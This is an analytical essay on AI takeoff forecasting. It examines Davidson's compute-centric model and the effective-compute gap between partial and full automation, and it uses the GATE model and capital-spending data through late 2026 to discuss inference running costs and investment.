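Davidson's model does not treat RL separately, so a FLOP spent on RL counts the same as a FLOP spent on pretraining. In a 2025 illustration from Epoch AI, a little of the new RL replaced most of a pretraining budget. The model could record this only as a ninefold rise in software efficiency. But RL's advantage shrinks as developers spend more on it, so anyone who projects the ninefold rise forward as ordinary software progress will overestimate how fast effective compute is growing.

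## The compute gap between partial and full automation

Davidson illustrates the effective-compute gap with a metaphor from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which human abilities form a landscape and AI is water rising over it. Low ground represents tasks that are easy for AI, and the area of each patch represents a task's economic value. The gap is how much more effective compute it takes to cover all the land than to cover a fifth of it. Nobody has trained a system at either level, so the *Takeoff speeds report* estimates the gap from eight kinds of indirect evidence. Its best guess of four orders of magnitude, or 10,000-fold, reflects a judgement about how to weigh that evidence.

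### Where the 10,000-fold estimate comes from

The requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP for full automation caps the gap at about 11.5 orders of magnitude, counted from the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of the largest run in mid-2022. The models of 2022 were weak, which lowers this limit. Davidson noted that AI revenue seemed to double about every two years, while training runs grew about tenfold over the same period. If the systems of 2022 could do 1% of cognitive tasks, 20% was a little over four doublings away, which puts the 20% mark above 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP and the gap below about 7.5 orders of magnitude. Davidson did not know how reliable the revenue estimates were.

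Progress within one kind of task gives a direct estimate of the gap. GPT-3 had about 2.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-2. Davidson's "extremely rough sense" was that once AI could do 20% of language-based tasks, two more improvements of that size would let it do them all, a gap of five orders of magnitude. He lowered this to four because training that follows newer scaling laws uses compute more efficiently. The board game Go suggests a narrower gap. Each doubling of training compute raised the rating of DeepMind's Go program by 300 to 700 points. About 2,800 points separate an intermediate amateur from the best player in the world, which is four to nine doublings, or one to three orders of magnitude.

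Comparisons between tasks suggest a wider gap. Lukas Finnveden extrapolated the scores of OpenAI's GPT models on a set of language benchmarks and found that passing 90% on the hardest would take about four to five orders of magnitude more compute than on the easiest. Davidson cut this to three, partly because one benchmark closely resembled the models' training task, then added two because paid work varies far more than benchmarks do. Reinforcement learning might add more. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the video game StarCraft II, had about as many weights as GPT-1 but took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train, compared with 10¹⁹ for GPT-1.

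Horizon length, a concept from *Bio Anchors*, is roughly how much data a model must process before it is clear whether a change to the model helped. If the easy tasks need a horizon of one second and the hardest need a year, the gap is about 7.5 orders of magnitude, because a year has about 30 million seconds. Davidson thought the real spread was smaller, perhaps ten seconds to a month, which still gives a gap of about five. He gave this argument little weight because people dispute whether horizon length is a useful concept.

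Comparisons of brain size suggest a narrower gap. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, which Davidson converts into a gap of one to two orders of magnitude. Among humans, a 10% larger brain is associated with about 4.5 more IQ points. If that relation held for a tenfold increase, it would add about 110 points, enough to go from 45 to 155. A model ten times larger needs about 100 times more training compute, so the gap would be two orders of magnitude. This extrapolates far beyond the range of human brain sizes.

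The last consideration also narrows the gap. Jobs consist of interlocking tasks, and handing only some of them to a machine can take so much work that firms wait until the machine can do nearly all of them. In that case AI would reach 20% automation only shortly before 100%.

| Evidence | Suggested gap, in orders of magnitude | Davidson's weight (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement for full automation | upper limit | 5 |
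| Limits of 2022 models | upper limit | 3 |
| Differences between tasks | about 5 | 4 |
| Progress within one kind of task | about 5 | 3 |
| Horizon length | more than 5 | 2 |
| Animal brains | about 3 | 2 |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Barriers to partial automation | smaller | 4 |

Davidson considers a gap of anywhere from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. His best guess is two or three if full automation needs only 10³⁰ FLOP, and five or six if it needs 10³⁸ or more.

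*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an unsigned review of his draft, argues that he probably underestimates the gap. The reviewer considers progress within one domain the wrong kind of evidence, because AI has already passed the whole human range in some domains while remaining below it in others. The reviewer also suspects that the brain comparisons give only lower bounds, because they place every ability on a single scale. The largest of several lower bounds is the informative one, and averaging them pulls the estimate down. According to the reviewer, if hard RL tasks need four orders of magnitude more compute than hard language tasks, and language tasks already span four, the total could exceed eight.

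The point about averaging is sound. Davidson himself writes in a post about the report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, that most of the evidence for a small gap ignores how uneven AI's abilities are. The AlphaStar comparison is weaker than it looks because AlphaStar, unlike today's reasoning models, wasn't built on a pretrained language model.

### How flatter returns widen the gap

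If a fixed gain in capability separates 20% automation from full automation, the compute gap in orders of magnitude is that gain divided by the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. If each tenfold increase adds a third less capability than Davidson assumed, a gap of four orders of magnitude becomes six.

At the upper end of Epoch AI's growth figures, physical compute grows fivefold a year and software adds another threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or about 1.18 orders of magnitude. At that rate, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes about 3.4 years and a gap of six takes about 5.1 years, assuming AI does not speed up its own development.

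This assumes that returns drop once and then hold steady. If they keep falling, the gap widens much faster. Say the first tenfold increase brings one unit of capability and full automation is four units away:

| Fall in returns with each tenfold increase | Gap, in orders of magnitude | Years at 15-fold annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 3.4 |
| 10% | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| 20% | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| 25% | never crossed | never |

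If each increase in compute improves a model 25% less than the one before, the total improvement approaches four times the first but never reaches it. In Magic's pretraining runs, the improvement shrank by more than 25% at the last step, but it was measured in loss, which is a poor proxy for capability.

Davidson's estimate depends less on pretraining than this arithmetic suggests, since only some of his evidence comes from language models. Averaging the five lines of evidence that have numerical guesses, using his weights, gives about 4.2, close to his figure of four. Two of the five rest mainly on GPT scaling, and they carry half the weight. Raising both from 5 to 7.5, to reflect returns that are a third lower, brings the average to about 5.4. Lower pretraining returns do not affect the evidence from brain sizes and training horizons. If the comparison between tasks gets most of the weight,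 as the reviewer favors, the gap widens by nearly as much as the arithmetic suggests.

### Which end of the gap moves

In Davidson's simulations, a wider gap brings full automation forward if the compute required for full automation stays fixed. With that requirement at 10³⁶ FLOP, widening the gap from four orders of magnitude to six lowers the requirement for 20% automation from 10³² FLOP to 10³⁰. At 15-fold annual growth, developers reach 20% automation 1.7 years earlier. When Davidson narrowed the gap in his model, takeoff became two years shorter, but full automation arrived three years later. For the same reason, he thinks avoiding full automation before 2060 would probably take both a high compute requirement and a narrow gap, according to his summary published by Open Philanthropy.

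If the 20% mark instead stays at 10³² FLOP, a gap of six orders of magnitude puts full automation at 10³⁸, which developers would reach about 1.7 years later than 10³⁶ at the same speed. Takeoff lengthens by the same amount in both cases, but full automation comes later in this case and earlier in the other.

Davidson's model handles the second case badly because it calculates the whole automation curve from the requirement for full automation and the gap. It places the 1% mark below the 20% mark by about half the gap. With a gap of four orders of magnitude, 1% automation needs about 10³⁰ FLOP. If the gap widens to seven because full automation has become harder, the 1% requirement falls to about 10²⁸·⁵, although the easy tasks haven't changed. One critic made this change and found that the investment "wake-up" at 6% automation came about two and a half years earlier in the model. When the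 critic rewrote the code to keep the requirements for early tasks fixed, the wake-up date didn't change and takeoff lasted 11 years instead of 8.6.

Davidson chose the curve for convenience. He guessed that the distance from 1% of tasks to 20% is at least as great as from 20% to 100%, but in some scenarios that would have implied that the models of 2022 could already do far more than 1% of tasks.

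A pretraining slowdown resembles the second case, but it is worse in one respect because it delays both the 20% mark and full automation, and it delays full automation more. Suppose the best current models are two orders of magnitude of compute short of the 20% mark and six short of full automation. If every further tenfold increase in compute is worth a third less than before, those distances become three and nine. AI then reaches 20% after about 2.6 years instead of 1.7, and 100% after 7.7 years instead of 5.1.

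The first case cannot describe this, because if full automation stayed six orders of magnitude of compute away and the gap widened to six, today's models would already be at the 20% mark. A disappointing training run is not evidence that AI can already do a fifth of all cognitive work.

Someone who trusts the brain-based requirement for full automation more than the recent trend could draw a different conclusion. If that requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP is right, flat returns now mean that AI will need more compute to reach 20% of tasks. The gap to full automation would then be narrower, and the curve would have to steepen after 20%. Davidson's curve already steepens somewhat, from about 10 percentage points per order of magnitude of compute between 1% and 20% to about 20 points after that. Slow early gains are therefore weak evidence of a slow takeoff unless there is also reason to expect small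 later gains.

### Progress from other sources

Measured pretraining returns describe what developers gain by adding chips and data, which is only part of the growth in effective compute. If only that part loses a third of its value, the fivefold annual increase in chips is worth about 0.47 orders of magnitude instead of 0.70, while software still adds 0.48. Crossing the original gap of four orders of magnitude then takes about 4.2 years, compared with 5.1 years if software is also discounted by a third.

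Faster software progress could make up the rest, but efficiency would have to grow about fivefold a year instead of threefold to restore the original 3.4 years. RL and longer reasoning at inference might supply some of this growth, though nobody has shown how far their gains extend to the hardest tasks, which determine the upper end of the gap.

Better algorithms can also change the returns to scale, as the transformer did. The unsigned review estimates the size of this effect by comparing transformers with LSTMs, an older network design. If the measured relation held from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP, treating the transformer's advantage as a fixed multiplier would understate it by a factor of about 150. Flat returns under present methods may therefore not last through the next change of design, and the compute gap could be narrower than the present curve implies.

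### Uneven abilities

Even with steady returns to compute, the gap would be wide if some tasks were far easier for AI than others. Davidson regards this as the main argument for a wide gap. As a historical comparison, he says people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, most of them in farming, with machines that were far from able to automate the rest.

AI has an advantage on tasks that resemble its pretraining data, have plentiful examples, or have answers that are easier to check than to find. It is at a disadvantage where a mistake would be catastrophic, as in driving, or where skills learned in simulation must work in the physical world. The move from pretraining to RL probably widens this difference, because money that once bought broad improvement now goes disproportionately to mathematics and programming. Progress on those tasks can bring the 20% mark closer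 without making the hardest tasks much easier to automate.

Uneven abilities therefore tend to widen the gap by lowering the compute needed for partial automation, while flatter pretraining returns widen it by raising the compute needed for full automation. Both lengthen takeoff, but uneven abilities can bring full automation forward because useful systems arrive earlier. A slowdown in pretraining that pushes developers towards RL could widen the gap in both ways.

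The effect depends on whether AI research is among the tasks that are easy to automate. AI research involves a lot of code that computers can test, and the reviewer notes that benchmarks make progress in the field easy to measure. Davidson expects AI to have automated 20% to 40% of the cognitive tasks in AI research by the time it can automate 20% of the wider economy, which would speed up that research by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 1.8. If AI research also includes a few tasks that are hard to automate, the compute gap between partial and full automation could be as wide there as in the wider economy.

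A longer takeoff weakens one of Davidson's arguments for a narrow gap. He expected firms to struggle with partial automation because they would have only a few years to reorganise. With more time, they could organise work around AI that does only some of the tasks, so less capable systems would become useful.

### Observing the 20% mark

No benchmark directly measures the share of tasks that AI could automate, and Davidson admits that such quantities mostly can't be measured straightforwardly. Revenue is a rough guide, though it lags behind what AI can do. Automating 1% of cognitive tasks would be worth about $500 billion a year, whereas estimates of AI revenue when he wrote ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion.

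Later estimates are also judgements, including the LessWrong revision's range of 1% to 10% for late-2024 models. Those two levels are about one order of magnitude apart on Davidson's curve, so the uncertainty about where AI stood in 2024 amounts to less than a year of growth at the 15-fold annual rate. The revision's three scenarios placed 4.5, 6 and 8 orders of magnitude between 1% and 100% automation, and the narrowest and widest differ by about three years of growth at the same rate.

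## Running costs and the number of AI workers

A wide compute gap delays the first system that can do every research task. How fast progress goes after that depends partly on how many copies of the system its developer can run. Takeoff models tend to assume a very large number, because the chips that trained the system can run it once training ends.

### From a training run to a workforce

Suppose a developer trains a system with 10²⁸ FLOP over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, so the hardware performs about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. One common but very uncertain estimate is that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If an AI worker needs the same amount, the hardware can run about 1.2 million workers, each on roughly one H100 chip. Because they can work around the clock, they can work as many hours as about 3.5 million people on eight-hour days.

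Other forecasters also expect large numbers of AI workers. *Counting AGIs*, a LessWrong post, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who thinks that training clusters in about 2027 could run "millions of instances" of a model, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. In the *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027, a detailed scenario of a fast takeoff, a leading company uses 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human speed.

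Another way to count workers is to divide the tokens a developer can generate by the tokens each worker would use. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) puts OpenAI's capacity at about 19 trillion tokens a day. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, so this capacity would equal 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which reduces the count to between 2.4 and 24 million. The combined estimate is 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million, and it covers only tasks that the AI can already do. Dividing the same chips' compute by the brain figure gives about 100,000 workers, so the brain-based method may well undercount.

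Chan and colleagues apply the token method to AI research and estimate that one developer could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers. They assume that AI able to do expert research will cost about as much to run as today's models. Ord thinks it could cost far more.

### A hundred times fewer workers

If developers reach a new level of ability by having models think for longer, each copy needs more compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that using 100 times more inference compute per task reduces the number of copies by the same factor. The 1.2 million workers would become about 12,000, each using 100 chips, or roughly $3 million of hardware.

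A factor of 100 is a plausible size for this burden. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of Ord's argument, estimates that a tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining. Replacing a hundredfold larger pretraining run would then take about 700 times more inference. But the larger run would also have produced a model that costs more to run, with about ten times as many weights by Hoffmann's square-root rule, so the net burden is about 70-fold. The studies behind the 0.7 estimate give values from 0.5 to 1, which put the net burden between 10-fold and 1,000-fold. Inference can replace training only within limits, so developers may be unable to make up a larger shortfall this way, however much they spend.

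Twelve thousand AI researchers would still outnumber the staff of the frontier labs, which Epoch AI estimates at around 10,000. But a developer also needs its chips for training, experiments and customers. If it used 6% of them for automated research, as in the AI 2027 forecast, it would have about 700 AI researchers instead of 70,000.

The shortage would affect more than one company. According to an October 2026 report in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* collection, the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. If each agent needed 100 times the hardware, the number would fall to between 0.3 and 1.7 million, far too few to take over most of the world's cognitive work. Since Davidson's definition of automation requires enough compute to run the AI, hardware needs this large could delay full automation even after a capable system exists.

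Research would fall by less than the number of workers. Researchers duplicate one another's efforts, and some steps cannot begin until others finish, so the last million workers add much less than the first 12,000. According to a July 2026 report in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* collection, limits on parallel work could delay runaway progress even with millions of virtual researchers. The loss of research would be larger if the burden made workers slower instead of fewer, a possibility that Ord raises. The systems Amodei describes, which run at 10 to 100 times human speed, would then run at between a tenth of human speed and human speed.

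Longer thinking also raises the cost of each task. Ord suggests that the first human-level systems could cost more than the people they would replace. If so, developers would earn no profits from them to spend on more chips. He sees a benefit in this, since researchers and policymakers could study the systems before AI transformed the economy.

According to the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, current frontier models complete tasks of the length at which they succeed half the time (their 50% task horizon) for roughly 3% of what a person would cost. If the first systems able to do all research needed 100 times as much compute per task as current models do, they would cost about three times as much as a person.

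Redwood Research itself draws a more optimistic conclusion, because the 3% has not risen as models have improved. Its *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising bills: a model may use more compute on the same task, or it may take on a larger task, for which a person would also charge more. Only the first reduces the number of workers that a given set of chips can replace. The fact that the 3% has not risen is good evidence that running costs have not held automation back so far, but weaker evidence about the hardest research tasks, which are much longer than those that models can complete half the time.

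### Whether the burden lasts

In its reply to Ord, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI agrees that RL helps largely by teaching models to use longer reasoning. But it expects the extra expense to fade sooner than Ord does, because the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly after the first system reaches it.

Several improvements together push the cost down. Developers can train a smaller model on a larger one's reasoning (distillation), train models to reason more concisely, serve them with more efficient software, and buy chips that do more arithmetic per dollar. Epoch AI gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about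 threefold over those eight months, but that is still a rate of about fivefold per year.

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of having AI do a given job falls "very roughly" five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that.

The dispute also concerns whether more RL could replace some of the extra thinking. Ord estimated the tradeoff from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, 100 times more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times more RL. Epoch AI considers this too little data for a firm conclusion, since OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes. It cites another study in which a newer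 RL method improved scores more than twice as fast as an older one, though with far less compute than OpenAI uses. If RL has become more efficient since o1, developers can replace more of the extra thinking with RL than Ord expected.

### How fast prices have fallen

Estimates of the price decline vary widely, partly because they measure different things. In the study that Chan and colleagues cite, the price per token at a fixed level of ability fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. These figures are of little use for reasoning models, which may use many more tokens on each task. Epoch AI, which produced them, now considers them poor evidence on this question and thinks they are unusually likely to be distorted by models having seen the test questions in training.

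Prices per task reflect the number of tokens used. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) cites estimates that the cost of solving a problem fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of competition problems, but only 3.23-fold a year on AIME 2024. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year.

The time a 100-fold burden takes to disappear is the logarithm of 100 divided by the logarithm of the yearly price fall.

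| Estimate | Yearly fall in price | Years to remove a 100-fold burden |
|---|---|---|
| Per task, AIME 2024 | 3.23-fold | 3.9 |
| Fixed capability, Epoch AI, low end | 5-fold | 2.9 |
| Per token, slowest-falling level | 9-fold | 2.1 |
| Fixed capability, Epoch AI, high end | 10-fold | 2.0 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 13-fold | 1.8 |
| Per task, MATH 500 | 24.5-fold | 1.4 |
| Per token, fastest-falling level | 900-fold | 0.7 |

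Most of these estimates imply a delay of one to four years, which is long compared with Davidson's median takeoff of about three years. AI would cost more than a person for a much shorter time. A system that starts at three times the human cost becomes cheaper than a person after about six months if prices fall tenfold a year, and after about 11 months at the AIME rate.

But prices can also fall because hardware gets cheaper or profit margins shrink, and neither lets the same chips run more workers. The LessWrong post *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* found much smaller price falls among models with open licences than among all models, and suggests that competition from cheap open models pushed down the prices of later proprietary ones. If better software accounts for half of a tenfold yearly fall, measured in orders of magnitude, each chip runs only about 3.2 times as many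 workers after a year. Software alone would then take four years to remove the whole burden.

Developers also keep adding hardware. Epoch AI estimates from chip sales that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute itself grew 2.6-fold. If a developer's own capacity grew at that faster pace and software improvements added another factor of 3.2 a year, its 12,000 AI workers would become 1.2 million in under two years. As a rough precedent, Ord wrote in early 2025 that leading companies might already have 100 times the effective compute of the first data centres that served GPT-4, which OpenAI had released less than two years earlier.

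Distillation may not remove all of the added running costs. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Zero, improved by repeatedly training its network to predict the moves the network chose after a long search. The finished program was rated about 5,185 when it searched before each move and 3,055 without search, which is still professional strength. Ord discusses the method as a way to move computation from use into training, but noted in October 2025 that nobody had yet seen a laboratory make it work for language models.

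### Telling a short delay from a long one

Tracking how much compute AI needs for a fixed set of hard jobs, such as research projects that developers could not have trained on, should show how long the delay will last. If that compute falls at least fivefold in the year after a system first manages the jobs, the shortage of workers will be brief. If it falls on public benchmarks but smaller models keep failing at new work, the shortage will last. Epoch AI sees a real risk of this. Heavily distilled models seem more brittle than others and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, and there is probably a size below which a model cannot act as a capable general agent.

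Compute per job is a better guide to running costs than price, because prices can rise when chips are scarce even if models are becoming more efficient. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* forecasts that a shortage will make access to the best models more expensive, while everyday users move to smaller ones. For a developer that uses its own chips for research, the main cost of the shortage would be lost revenue from customers it turned away.

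The cost of running the best models could also keep rising while the cost of each older ability falls. Gundlach and colleagues observe that much of the progress on difficult benchmarks has come from using more expensive models. If each year's best system needs ten times as much compute as the last for a job of the same length, and efficiency improves fivefold, the cost per job at the frontier doubles every year and AI workers there stay scarce. Redwood's 3% would then climb steadily, which makes it worth watching as models take on longer tasks.

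Returns to pretraining may affect how fast running costs fall. Epoch AI notes that models are rapidly getting better at solving problems without writing out steps, which reduces the number of tokens they need. This trend does not seem to come from RL and may require larger models. If so, diminishing returns to pretraining would push developers towards long reasoning and also slow the improvement that makes it cheaper. The scores of new, larger models on problems they must answer immediately would give an early sign of this.

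## Investment and the growth of compute

Running costs also affect how much money a developer has for its next system. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more compute, which developers use to build better AI. Davidson's model has a loose version of this loop, in which training budgets rise with the output of the whole economy. A real developer must decide whether each larger run is worth its price.

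### When a larger run pays for itself

Suppose a model cost C to train and will earn P over its useful life, after running costs. A run ten times larger costs an extra 9C. Let ε stand for how strongly earnings respond to compute, so that ten times more compute multiplies earnings by 10^ε. The larger run pays for itself if

P × (10^ε − 1) > 9C

If ε is one half, the larger run multiplies earnings by about 3.2 and is worthwhile when P is more than 4.2 times C. If flatter returns lower ε to one third, earnings grow only 2.15-fold, and P must be more than 7.8 times C. Each scale-up also makes the next one harder to justify, because costs rise tenfold and earnings rise by less. A developer whose model earns 20 times its training cost would scale up twice if ε is one half and once if it is one third.

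Cheaper compute lets spending grow again. If spending has to keep pace with earnings, it grows each year at ε/(1 − ε) times the growth rate of efficiency, counting both chips and algorithms. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, spending can grow fourfold a year when ε is one half, but only twofold when ε is one third.

Competition makes developers more willing to spend. If a rival's better model would take the customers anyway, a developer compares the new model's total earnings with its full cost, and with ε at one third the run is worthwhile once P is 4.6 times C. Investors can also fund training runs long before customers pay for them. Davidson thought AI revenue had doubled while training runs grew tenfold, which implies that ε is about 0.3 or less. On those figures, customers could not have paid for the growth in training runs before 2022.

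### Investment in GATE

In *GATE*, an all-knowing planner decides how much the world invests, and no companies compete. With the default settings, world output is

Y = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35

where A is a fixed level of technology, K is the stock of ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, and T combines all labour tasks. Each task can be done by people, and by AI workers too once AI has automated it. The tasks are complements, so a shortage of labour on one of them holds back the value of the rest. The elasticity of substitution between them is about 0.6.

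These settings limit how much partial automation can raise output. If AI workers are unlimited on a share f of tasks and people move to the others, output rises by at most a factor of (1 − f)^−1.65 before the capital stock grows. That factor is 1.4 when AI does 20% of tasks, 3.1 at 50% and 14 at 80%. Automating the last tasks adds the most output, so a planner who is sure of automating them has reason to spend heavily long before that happens.

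Each year the planner divides output among consumption, chips, hardware research, software research, and ordinary capital, and divides compute between training and running AI. The planner values consumption about 5% less for each year of delay. Chips lose 30% of their capacity a year. Under *GATE*'s formula, expanding the world's stock of chips by 50% in one year costs 3.75 times the normal price per chip, and doubling it costs ten times the normal price.

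Even so, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the planner's best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. The paper explains that workers earn about $50 trillion a year worldwide and that full automation would let AI capture much of this income, so reaching full automation sooner is worth a huge upfront investment. In the model, growth passes 20% a year when AI can do only about 30% of tasks.

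Potlogea and Ho consider the default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and cannot fully explain why actual investment is so much lower than the model predicts. Epoch AI presents the model's output as conditional forecasts that are most useful for their general patterns. One such pattern is that investment can far exceed revenue if investors are confident about what AI will eventually do.

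### Flatter returns in GATE

In *GATE*'s default settings, AI can already do 10% of tasks, and the other 90% become automatable as effective compute rises from 10³⁰·⁵ to 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP. Each tenfold increase therefore automates 15% of all tasks. If each tenfold increase from the same starting point automated only 10%, full automation would need 10³⁹·⁵ FLOP, which is still within the range users can choose.

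The model limits how much of that increase technology can supply. Chips can become at most 100,000 times more efficient and software about 10,000 times, while longer thinking can substitute for a training run about 300 times larger. Together, these gains would raise the largest run at the start of 2025 to the equivalent of about 10³⁷·² FLOP. This is enough for full automation under the default assumptions but about 200 times too little with the flatter returns, and the planner would have to make up the difference with larger budgets.

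Running costs would also rise. If a task needs more training compute than the largest run provides, the AI workers on that task become 100 times more expensive to run for each factor of ten in the shortfall. Modeling flatter returns in *GATE* only by widening the compute gap would misrepresent them, for the same reason as in Davidson's model.

Potlogea and Ho also used *GATE*'s option for uncertain investors. They assumed that investors saw a 50% chance that automation would never pass 30% of tasks, and believed research investment to be only a tenth as productive as it really was. Together, these assumptions cut initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. The research assumption alone had little effect, so most of the cut came from the belief that automation might stall.

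This model probably understates how investors would react to flattening. All the curves its investors consider possible are identical until the point where each one stops, so they get no early warning from shrinking gains. The true curve also always reaches full automation. Real investors would see disappointing AI models earlier and would have no guarantee of reaching full automation.

### What slower compute growth would do

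Compute growth could also slow because money or chips run short. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the effect on task horizons. In its model, the horizon depends on effective training compute, and software progress depends only on experiment compute. Because ideas get harder to find, software efficiency keeps improving at a steady rate only if experiment compute keeps growing.

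Task horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025. Given that, the model implies the two growth rates are proportional, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth. The model therefore rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers, whose number kept growing as before, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

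Whitfill and colleagues tested the link between training compute and task horizons on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but share nearly the same algorithms. A tenfold increase in training compute multiplied the task horizon by about 2.8. A single slope fitted the 30 data points well, although the gains levelled off among the largest models. Most of the horizons were inferred from benchmark scores, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive.

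The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which compute grows at close to its earlier rate until about 2028 and then slows. In this forecast, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The delay is greater for longer tasks and higher reliability because AI reaches those milestones later, when compute is already growing slowly.

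When Whitfill and colleagues let the gain from compute shrink as training runs grow, as the levelling off suggested, the delay to a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven. The seven-year estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates a slight bend in the results of two model families far beyond the sizes tested. The finding that shrinking gains lengthen the delay is more reliable, because each milestone then needs more compute while compute is growing more slowly.

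*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's horizon measure, also predicts that compute limits will slow horizon growth, but that more investment in algorithms will make up part of the loss. Whether that happens depends on how well researchers, human or AI, can substitute for experiments.

### Spending up to late 2026

In late 2026, the slowdown in OpenAI's projection was still about two years away, and spending was rising fast. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) counts more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Most of the four companies also raised their full-year spending plans between January and October.

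| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January ($ billion) | Plan for 2026, as of October ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–740 |

The total is less than 1% of world output, and about a thirtieth of what *GATE*'s planner would have spent a year earlier.

Sales are growing more slowly than this spending. Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39% to $46 billion in the quarter. Amazon, Google and Meta together had $36.4 billion left after capital spending in the third quarter of 2025, and a shortfall of $45.2 billion a year later. Microsoft was the exception, as its Azure cloud revenue rose 48% and its capital spending rose 30%.

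Borrowing has filled much of the gap. In the first nine months of 2026, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

Cloud revenue includes what AI laboratories pay for computing, but some of that money comes from the cloud companies themselves. According to *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta*, an analysis on a German investor site, Microsoft and Alphabet were due to be anchor investors in Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026. Finance.ua reports that Meta planned to sell $95 billion of securities backed by chipmakers, including Nvidia. Sales that suppliers finance are weaker evidence that AI is worth its cost than sales to ordinary businesses.

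### Chips, memory and power

More money does not immediately buy more compute. Microsoft planned to spend $50 billion in the third quarter but spent $45.2 billion, because other companies were late in delivering computing capacity it had arranged to use, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, expected spending to accelerate in the first half of 2027, partly because memory and storage cost more. Higher prices raise spending without adding compute, so growth in dollars overstates growth in compute.

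New computing capacity takes years to build. According to the evidence behind *GATE*, it takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from starting a chip factory to producing chips. Data centres also need electricity on the scale of cities. Oracle plans to add 7 gigawatts of data-centre capacity over the next few years, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出*, and one gigawatt can supply about 750,000 American homes.

Forecasts for 2027 imply that spending will keep rising, but at a slower rate. Alphabet's budget roughly doubled in 2026, to about $200 billion, and the company expects to spend more than $300 billion in 2027, an increase of about 50%. If a laboratory's spending on research compute grew at the same rates, and chips delivered 40% more computation per dollar each year, its compute would grow 2.8-fold in 2026 and 2.1-fold in 2027. Under the proportional rule of Whitfill and colleagues, task horizons would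 then lengthen slightly more than 25% more slowly in 2027 than in 2026. LaC News24 cites a Bank of America estimate that the big cloud companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, leaving them $163 billion short of cash.

### Why spending outlasted the pretraining slowdown

The simplest explanation is that customers are using more AI. Microsoft put about 75% of its capital spending in the third quarter into short-lived equipment such as chips, up from 50% a year earlier, which is consistent with serving existing demand. If demand explains most of the increase, the new chips mainly run existing models. They add AI workers and revenue, but the largest training runs may grow much more slowly than total spending. A takeoff model that ties the size of training runs too closely to total spending will then predict full automation too early.

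Developers may also have moved compute from pretraining to RL, in which case effective compute can keep growing until returns to RL also shrink. Or larger pretraining runs may have stayed worthwhile, and developers only lacked the chips for them. The larger runs of 2026 are consistent with this last explanation, which would require the least change to the takeoff models.

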